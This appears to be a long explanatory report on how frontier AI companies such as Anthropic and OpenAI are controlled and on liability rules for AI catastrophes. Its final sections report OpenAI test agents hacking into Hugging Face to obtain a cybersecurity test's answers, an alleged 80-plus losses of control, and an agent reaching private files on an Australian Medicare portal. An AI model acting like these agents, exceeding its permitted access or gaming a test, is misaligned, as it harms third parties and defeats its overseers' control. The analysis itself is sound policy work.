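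The right to sue appears to matter less for profits than lawyers might expect, since Danish foundations do well almost without it. The foundations must publish audited accounts that disclose any deals with their directors, which makes theft harder to hide. People with the power to sue may also have aims of their own. When the American trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey considered selling the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court and stopped the sale, to the relief of local workers. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick studied how investors reacted and concluded that the trust's control was inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey outperformed its industry over the four years around the proposed sale.

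Directors may also be easier to trust in Denmark than in most countries. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from several countries, describes foundation ownership as financially sustainable but says it needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

### Giving a veto to someone with nothing to gain

Some organisations give power to a person, who might be called a disinterested controller, on condition that she has no financial stake, so that she can protect people other than the owners. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both draw on this idea. Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, in *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, propose a version for prisons, in which a private company does the daily work under state-appointed supervisors.

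Removing a controller's financial stake can protect outsiders. The earlier gamble gained the owners $5 million on average and cost others $15 million. A controller with 10% of the shares could expect to gain $500,000 by approving it, while one with no shares would gain nothing, so even a mild dislike of harming strangers would make her refuse.

A board member with no financial stake would gain nothing by approving a safe project that earned the owners $5 million and harmed nobody. If understanding the project took her two weekends, she might delay it or approve it unread. Removing her stake takes away a reason to decide wrongly, but her reason to decide well still has to come from her sense of duty, her reputation, or somebody who can replace her. She may also have private benefits that a ban on shares doesn't remove, such as the managers' friendship or the prestige of her seat.

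A controller who protects outsiders has a harder task than a Danish foundation director. The director can compare the company's profits with a rival's, and the founder has usually left instructions to keep the business healthy. The controller must sometimes give up visible profits to prevent harm that may never appear in any accounts. If she succeeds, the harm doesn't occur, and the owners can say that she wasted their money. The profitability of Maersk and Carlsberg therefore doesn't show whether she would keep protecting outsiders under pressure from the owners.

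A controller with no financial stake also depends on the managers for information. At DuPont in 1984, such a controller could have insisted on limiting C8 pollution without losing money, but only if somebody had told her what the company knew about the chemical.

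## Who controls frontier AI companies and what they stand to gain or lose

Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have both given legal power to people who are supposed to protect the public as well as the shareholders. In both companies, other people have far more money at stake and some means of resisting those who hold this power. Meta and SpaceX have a more familiar arrangement, in which a founder owns much of the company and controls it.

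### Two shares that control Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI systems, filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold the shares for $83 each, and they closed the first day at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others may still receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

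Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other interests against profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before listing in America, Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Like the head of a state railway, directors with so many goals are hard to hold to account, so the choice of directors may matter more than the wording of their duty.

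Two special shares largely determine who chooses Anthropic's directors, and neither carries any right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. Seven founders hold the only Class F share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors.

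The public can buy only Class A shares in Anthropic, which have one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one, even though Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

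Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can usually decide how to use the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore doesn't control the share by himself. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, so the Class A holders in effect decide the matter.

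The arrangement rules out the kind of hostile takeover that Manne thought would discipline managers. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general votes and no say over the trust's four seats.

### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

The trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would have to act through the board, where the four directors they elect could outvote the other three. If those four refused to remove him, the trustees could replace them and try again. The founders couldn't protect him by removing the four, because that power belongs to the trust. But the founders could elect him to one of the other seats.

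The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to a company statement cited in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In late October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of America's central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

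Other people may still be able to override the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, according to Fortune (2026). But loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders would presumably take part through their Class E shares, a separate class that pays nothing and votes only on limited matters.

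If Mowshowitz is right, the size of the required majority matters a great deal. If the rules required the consent of 85% of employees, a worried 16% could protect the trust, whereas the founders could assemble a simple majority much more easily. Requiring employees' consent also gives the decision to people who know the technology and don't answer to Amazon or Google. But many of them also own ordinary shares, so they would lose money if they backed the trust in a dispute over a profitable product.

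The trust has also gone months without a majority on the board. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported on 7 October that the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three even by voting together. The trustees may have been searching carefully for a replacement or waiting for the new structure, but an owner who feared losing control of her company would probably have filled the seat sooner.

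The founders' special share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Libnanews describes a further period of 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Class A holders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make it slower to replace. The trust would keep its majority, so its power would grow as the founders left. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look suited to corporate governance but not to judging the safety of AI. If so, they would depend heavily on what Anthropic's researchers told them.

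### What the founders and executives have at stake

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, including some options and shares not yet received. Amodei's 245 million shares were nearly 1.4% of the company on the fully diluted count and worth about $20 billion at the offer price. In 2014, the typical chief executive of a large American company held a 0.34% stake worth $67 million. Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

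Amodei's pay is small compared with his shareholding. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, he received about $18 million in 2025, of which $654,167 was salary and most of the rest was shares and options. A 1% rise in the share price from $83 would have made him more than $200 million richer, about eleven times that year's pay. His salary has since risen to $1.38 million, still far less than that gain. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, received no new shares in 2025 and earned $720,250.

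Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, but this weakens their incentive to raise its value only if they care less about money for their charities than about money for themselves. Suppose that releasing a new system before its safety tests were complete would raise the company's value by 1%, and that Amodei would give up $50 million to avoid the risk to the public. With his present holding he would gain about $200 million, so he would release the system. If he had already given away 80% of his shares and no longer cared what happened to them, he would gain only $40 million and would wait. Donors usually do care what their gifts will buy, however. If he valued a dollar for his charities as much as a dollar for himself, the pledge would leave his incentive unchanged, and he might feel more justified in acting on it.

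The founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing their votes. Lichtenberg reports that each can keep a say over the Class F share after parting with 98% of their holding. Any four founders together now own roughly 5.4% of the fully diluted company. If they gave away 98% of that, they would own about 0.1% and could still direct a majority of the general votes. Their stake would be tiny relative to the company, though each founder's part would still be worth about $400 million at the offer price.

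The Tech Portal reports that the founders must also wait up to 365 days after the listing to sell most of their shares, while most other holders must wait up to 180 days. A year's delay makes it harder to profit from a brief burst of enthusiasm, the temptation Jensen saw in overvalued companies. It would do little to prevent harm that takes much longer to appear, as the harm from C8 did.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. Like the debt Jensen recommended, such fixed commitments restrain waste, but they also make it costly to delay a profitable system for safety reasons. For now, the company has a cushion, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and about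 $79 billion more from the listing.

On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had earlier read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Both can be true if Anthropic would delay a particular system it thought unsafe but would not otherwise fall behind its rivals. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, because the company decides which systems are unsafe.

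### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. It later created a business to raise money from investors, but left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and the independent ones held no shares. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

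Altman returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and employees with valuable stakes in the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

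OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay and work for his successor. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with little left in it. Employees had good financial reasons to support Altman, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at over $80 billion. But many may have signed the letter because they admired him, feared for their jobs, or distrusted directors who explained so little, and their motives can't be determined from the letter itself.

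The directors may also have been careless. They announced the decision without preparing investors or staff and appointed two temporary replacements within three days. Directors with a fortune in the company might have planned the change better or never attempted it. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded that the board had acted within its authority and that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal. It did not find that the board had acted because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of its work. The episode is therefore good evidence that directors without a stake can find their power hard to use, but it reveals little about whether they would use it to protect the public.

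Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. The companies' legal positions do differ, because Anthropic's trust works through a board that also includes directors elected by shareholders. But Anthropic's seven founders lead much of its work, and they and their staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

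### OpenAI since its restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit parent would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

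The foundation also kept a safety committee with the power to stop the release of an AI system. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the two, but it applies only if someone recognises that a decision concerns safety.

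OpenAI's foundation is much less separate from its company than the Danish foundations are from theirs. At the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman. An exception was the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee, who sat only on the foundation's board. The foundation also has an interest in the share price because it owns 26% of the company. If that stake rose in value by $10 billion, the foundation would have $10 billion more to spend on charity, and its directors might reasonably want that money even though none of it would be theirs.

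Altman received no shares in the restructuring, which is unusual for the head of an AI company. His case helps test the idea that a manager without shares would feel less pressure to grow. Under him, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $50 billion, according to figures the company gave investors in the autumn of 2026, The Paypers reports. Jan Leike, who left a senior safety post there in 2024 and soon joined Anthropic, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is one insider's view, and employees and investors with shares could have pushed Altman in that direction regardless of what he wanted. But fame, influence and belief in the technology can also drive a chief executive to expand, and a ban on owning shares would not remove those motives.

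Someone with no shares in OpenAI can still have a financial interest in its decisions. Altman owned a large stake in Reddit, a discussion website, when Reddit agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data. OpenAI said that another executive had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Those precautions resemble Fama and Jensen's separation of proposal from approval, and they work only to the extent that the directors are in fact independent.

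Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI went on to complete it. As with the sale of Hershey, the person most willing to sue over a charity's purpose may also have other interests. Musk owned a rival AI company, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which the board turned down.

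The attorneys general own no shares and run no rival company, but a persistent company may get them to give in. A critic interviewed by Fortune suggested that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, the company might ask them to change the 2025 agreement. OpenAI is expected to go public in 2027 at the earliest, so investors have not yet had the chance to demand such a change in public.

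### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can outvote all other shareholders combined when electing directors, who alone can dismiss him. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, listed in June 2026 with power concentrated in Elon Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. SpaceX paid him only $54,080 in 2025. It has promised him more shares with extra votes if its value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*.

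| Controller | Voting power | Financial stake | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Elect and remove four of seven directors | None | The trustees choose their successors; founders and employees can reportedly overrule the trust |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of general votes | About 10% of the company, nearly $150 billion | The board can dismiss them as executives, but shareholders can't take away their special share |
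| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all the company's directors | About 26% at the restructuring | The attorneys general can challenge its conduct |
| Sam Altman | One seat on each board | No shares from the restructuring | OpenAI's board |
| Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | About 13% of Meta | Meta's board, which he can replace |
| Elon Musk | Controls SpaceX's general votes | SpaceX's largest shareholder | SpaceX's board, which he can replace |

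Founder control doesn't seem to have hurt the shareholders of technology companies in general. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors accept weaker voting rights mainly when they badly want to buy, so the founders who kept control probably had better companies to begin with.

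The effect of founder control on people outside the company is harder to predict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the matter at annual meetings, but the company resisted. Some outside shareholders wanted more protection for the public than the managers did, perhaps because they foresaw the cost or because they cared about children. Anthropic's founders are similarly shielded from activists, but they answer to a board whose majority they don't elect.

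### Too little to lose, or too much to gain

The case for a trust like Anthropic's starts from the fact that the founders could make money by taking risks at the public's expense. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* observes that companies often pay directors in shares, which helps align their interests with those of stockholders. A trustee with no shares doesn't have this reason to favour profit. But the directors whom the trustees elect may have shares, and those directors, rather than the trustees, would vote on whether to delay a dangerous system.

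Sceptics reply that the trustees may be unable to do anything about it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post from before the listing, says that the trust has to act against "massively incentivized stakeholders". An agreement could easily give trustees too little power for this, even if nobody meant to weaken them. The S-1 describes the trust's control over four seats, which answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show what would happen if the trustees used that control against the founders. OpenAI's experience is a reason for doubt.

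A legal paper described in Fortune argues that Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's, but that neither company has removed the conflict between mission and investors. Anthropic's trustees are at least separate from the board they elect, but that separation also gives them less direct access to information. A trustee who meets the company occasionally may learn of a danger only if an executive chooses to mention it.

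A large stake can also make founders careful. An accident that cost Anthropic $100 billion would cost Amodei well over $1 billion. A company worth more than $1 trillion could pay for such an accident, so its owners have far more to lose than those in the earlier gamble. But the stake encourages care only if the company has to pay for the damage, and the S-1 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which no company could pay for. Founders and their families would suffer in such a catastrophe like everyone else. Unlike the public, though, they would collect billions if the risk paid off, so they might accept a chance of disaster that the public would refuse.

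Which danger is greater depends partly on how often the trustees need to overrule Anthropic's leaders. A trust that seldom intervenes does little harm if those leaders would usually stop a dangerous release themselves. If they wouldn't, trustees who lack information or hesitate to provoke a walkout would fail when they were needed. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case, because the trustees don't intervene in either.

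### Pay for safety

The boards of these companies could give executives a financial reason to be careful by tying some of their pay to safety. Anthropic's 2026 awards to its top executives depend on their staying with the company and on the listing. NDTV Profit's report on the awards mentions no safety target, and quotes the company's aim as keeping its leaders and aligning their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Musk's promised shares depend on SpaceX's value and its progress towards Mars. Microsoft came closer to tying pay to safety in 2024, when it announced that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in computer security.

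A safety bonus would have to be very large to affect a founder. If releasing a system early raised Anthropic's value by 1%, a founder would gain ten times as much as from a $20 million bonus for waiting. The bonus might matter more to a salaried executive such as Rao, who didn't start with billions of dollars of shares.

Choosing what to measure is a harder problem. Executives offered a bonus for few reported incidents could earn it by preventing incidents or by discouraging staff from reporting them. A bonus for completed safety tests would encourage quick and easy tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a fixed salary may do less harm than either bonus.

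Their reasoning supports a proposal to pay an AI company's internal risk evaluators, who judge whether its systems are dangerous, in cash instead of shares. Suppose an evaluator owns $5 million of stock, and reporting that a new system is unsafe would delay its release and cut the share price by 4%. The report would cost her $200,000. If she were paid in cash and owned no shares, it would cost her nothing directly, so she would have less reason to judge the system safe when the evidence is unclear.

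Paying her in cash would not make her independent, because her managers could still dismiss her. If her job were worth $1 million to her and an unwelcome report raised her chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, the report would still cost her $100,000 on average. Her managers would also need to give up the power to dismiss her, or share it with someone who had no stake in the launch. And the company would have to address the $5 million in shares she already owned, since switching her future pay to cash would not affect them.

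The best candidates might refuse to work as evaluators if the company paid them in cash instead of shares. At a fast-growing company they would watch colleagues become rich on their shares, and the company might have to offer them a much higher salary to compensate. Some people would accept less because they cared about the work, and they might be the best suited to it. The company would also have to avoid paying evaluators for each danger they found, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate. An evaluator on a fixed salary has little to gain from reporting a danger or from reporting none, so the quality of her work would depend on her conscience, her professional reputation and whether anyone checked her conclusions.

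## Who pays when an AI company causes harm

Limited liability may lead the owners of an AI company to prefer a risk when the company could do far more damage than it could pay for. Making managers more loyal to those owners would not help. The most promising remedies charge the company before a catastrophe, while it still has the money, but the law in late 2026 does little of this.

### The judgment-proof problem

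Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they can't pay the damages they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects their behaviour. If a man with $30,000 causes an accident and owes $100,000, he loses only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives him no reason to be careful.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion is about to release a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The average harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its $1 trillion, so its average loss is $1 billion. A precaution costing $4 billion would remove the danger. On average, buying it would leave society $6 billion better off and the owners $3 billion worse off. A manager who is perfectly loyal to the owners would refuse to buy it, and giving her more shares wouldn't change her mind. This is the same limited-liability gamble, except that the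 company gains by saving money on safety.

The victims might collect much less than $1 trillion. Much of an AI company's value lies in future sales and in staff who can leave, and the disaster could end those sales and drive the staff away. The owners would still lose that value, so the threat of losing it could make them somewhat careful even if the victims received almost nothing.

Companies in this position also take on activities they should avoid altogether. If no precaution existed and the release would earn $3 billion, the company would go ahead despite the $10 billion of average harm. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Smaller companies have even less reason to be careful. A start-up worth $10 billion would pay at most $10 million to remove a danger that the larger company would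 pay $1 billion to remove.

The liability rule can affect whether a company takes a precaution. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $700 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the company refuses it because it reduces the company's average loss by only $500 million. Under negligence, the company buys it if courts accept it as proper care, because it then removes the whole $1 billion average loss. The company would not spend $4 billion under either rule.

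Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. One reason is that a ruined company would have lost the money anyway, which makes precautions slightly cheaper. In this example, though, that effect lowers the cost of the $700 million precaution by only $350,000, far too little to change the decision.

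### Charging for near misses

A company bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay for the harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a company that can still pay causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Weil would let each victim collect another $20 million, for a total of $2 billion.

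An award equal to the average harm is large enough only if a near miss is certain to happen. Suppose the company in the earlier example has a 10% chance of a near miss, which the $4 billion precaution would also prevent. An award of $10 billion would raise its average loss by only $1 billion, to $2 billion, so the company would still refuse the precaution. The award would have to exceed $30 billion to change the decision. The company could pay that, so the remedy can work if courts set the award high enough.

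Weil's proposal fails if near misses are too rare. Since the company can't pay more than $1 trillion, a near miss would need at least a 0.3% chance for any award to justify the precaution. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly when companies don't expect such warnings. A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. A $500 million filter that did this would be a much cheaper way to avoid punitive damages than the $4 billion precaution. One reply in the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's argument, acknowledges this danger and proposes basing punitive damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

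American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate with less evidence, because they have to act before anything has gone wrong. He also prefers strict liability to negligence, because negligence requires only established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

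### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company cannot pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

Suppose there are five companies worth $1 trillion each. If one causes the $10 trillion disaster, the victims could now collect up to $5 trillion. But the responsible company loses no more than $1 trillion, so it still refuses the $4 billion precaution on its own. Its four rivals now have a reason to intervene, because each faces an average loss of $1 billion from a disaster it didn't cause. If each contributed $750 million, they would cover the precaution's $3 billion net cost to the company, and each would be $250 million better off.

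That bargain could easily fail, because each rival would prefer the others to pay. If one refused, the remaining three would have to pay $1 billion each and would gain nothing. The rivals would also have to know about the danger, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to hide unreleased systems from one another. Friedman expects shared liability to encourage companies to watch one another and agree on safety practices, and suggests an exemption from competition law to make this easier.

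The rule could even make companies less careful if rivals began paying too soon. If rivals covered everything above $200 billion, the responsible company's average loss would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. Friedman's simplest solution is to make rivals pay only once that company has nothing left. But he thinks society might sometimes want to keep such a company in business, for example if it were close to a safety breakthrough. In that case, he would consider making it repay its rivals over time.

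### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn the cost of a future disaster into a yearly bill. If the law required the company to insure against the full $10 trillion, and an insurer charged the average cost of claims, the premium would be $10 billion. The effect of the insurance depends on whether the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution.

| | Average cost without the precaution | Average cost with it | Decision |
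|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1 billion | $4 billion | Refuses |
| Full insurance, insurer can check | $10 billion | $4 billion | Buys |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | $10 billion | $14 billion | Refuses |

In the last case, the insurer charges $10 billion whatever the company does, because it expects the company to take no care. Insurance then removes even the reason the company already had to be careful. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

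*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that when insurers can't see how careful a company is, requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring them to buy liability insurance. An asset requirement doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful for companies that meet it, but it shuts out companies whose work would do more good than harm. A requirement of $10 trillion would shut out every AI company.

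No insurer could pay $10 trillion either. If the company added $500 billion of cover to its own $1 trillion, its average cost would rise only to $1.5 billion. It would need more than $3 trillion of cover before the precaution was worth buying. If the law required that much cover and nobody would sell it, the law would in effect ban the system's release.

Weil accepts that companies would have to keep a system off the market if they could neither insure it nor raise enough capital to cover the risk themselves. He sees the insurer as a more cautious decision maker who would demand evidence of safety. But keeping the system off the market would be a mistake if it would do much more good than harm with the precaution in place.

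### Making executives pay

Personal liability that put their household property at risk seems to have made New England bankers more cautious, but an AI executive's property is tiny compared with a $10 trillion disaster. Suppose an executive owns 0.01% of the company, a stake worth $100 million. The precaution would cost her $400,000 through her shares and reduce her expected loss by $100,000, so she is $300,000 better off refusing it. Because the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand, a personal penalty would have to be as bad for her as losing $300 million to change her mind.

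She couldn't pay such a fine, although the threat of prison might deter her. Shavell notes that criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, but are expensive for society to impose. A penalty for near misses could be far smaller. If a near miss had a 10% chance of happening, a fine of just over $3 million would be enough to deter this executive. Deterring a founder who owns 1.4% of the company would take a fine of more than $420 million, which he could pay from his $14 billion in shares.

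Personal fines would therefore have some of the same weaknesses as Weil's punitive damages. They would also fail if the company reimbursed the executive or insured her against them. And if executives couldn't control whether a near miss happened, large fines might drive careful people out of the job without making anyone safer.

### Certificates in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting AI companies choose to be inspected by private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. Companies found to meet a high standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their systems.

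Suppose the $10 trillion disaster in the example would come from a customer's misuse. Protection from lawsuits would then be worth at most $1 billion to the company. If the inspectors required the $4 billion precaution, the company would decline the certificate and keep its $1 billion risk. If they required only $600 million of weaker measures, it would take the certificate and have less reason to do anything more.

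The certificate's protection would be worth more to a company if courts awarded punitive damages for near misses, or if it also covered many smaller lawsuits. Ball's proposal could therefore work better alongside Weil's than alone, although Weil's would increase liability and Ball's would limit it. Ball includes safeguards against inspectors competing to be lenient. But the protection he proposes covers misuse by customers, so it wouldn't have applied when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

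### The rules in late 2026

Regulators can punish a company for neglecting safety before anyone is hurt, which avoids the problem of bankruptcy. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose AI systems up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $67.8 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Even if the company in the example were certain to pay that fine for skipping the precaution, skipping it would cost a total of $3 billion on average, still less than taking it.

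Illinois will require annual audits of AI companies from 2028. An audit could give courts and insurers the information they need to make a disaster more expensive for the company, but it doesn't do that by itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It includes internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

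Ordinary lawsuits can still be expensive for a company when the victims know who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. In July 2026 a court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied without permission, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). The damage from OpenAI's two security incidents also seems to have been small enough for the company to pay for easily, but the victims have so far received much less from OpenAI.

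### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

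Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The $100 million is less than one day's revenue at OpenAI's later annualized rate of $50 billion. Hugging Face's chief executive was not suing at the time, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

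A public interest law group did sue OpenAI in September, and *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the case without merit. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). No court had ruled when California filed its case.

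California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for example by including misleading statements to the public. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices, either of which could cost the company far more.

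In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. For a company racing its rivals, a delay may cost more than the penalties. But OpenAI chose to slow down, so the delay doesn't show that the law would have forced a less willing company to do the same.

California's complaint names OpenAI's foundation and its business as defendants. It names no executives, but it leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants later. States can sue executives personally, as Florida did with Sam Altman in a separate case about ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

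### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data gained access to private files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The files contained general Medicare data, and OpenAI says its review found no access to patients' records. The company discovered the breach in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a government agency's general address. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman a week before OpenAI formally told the government.

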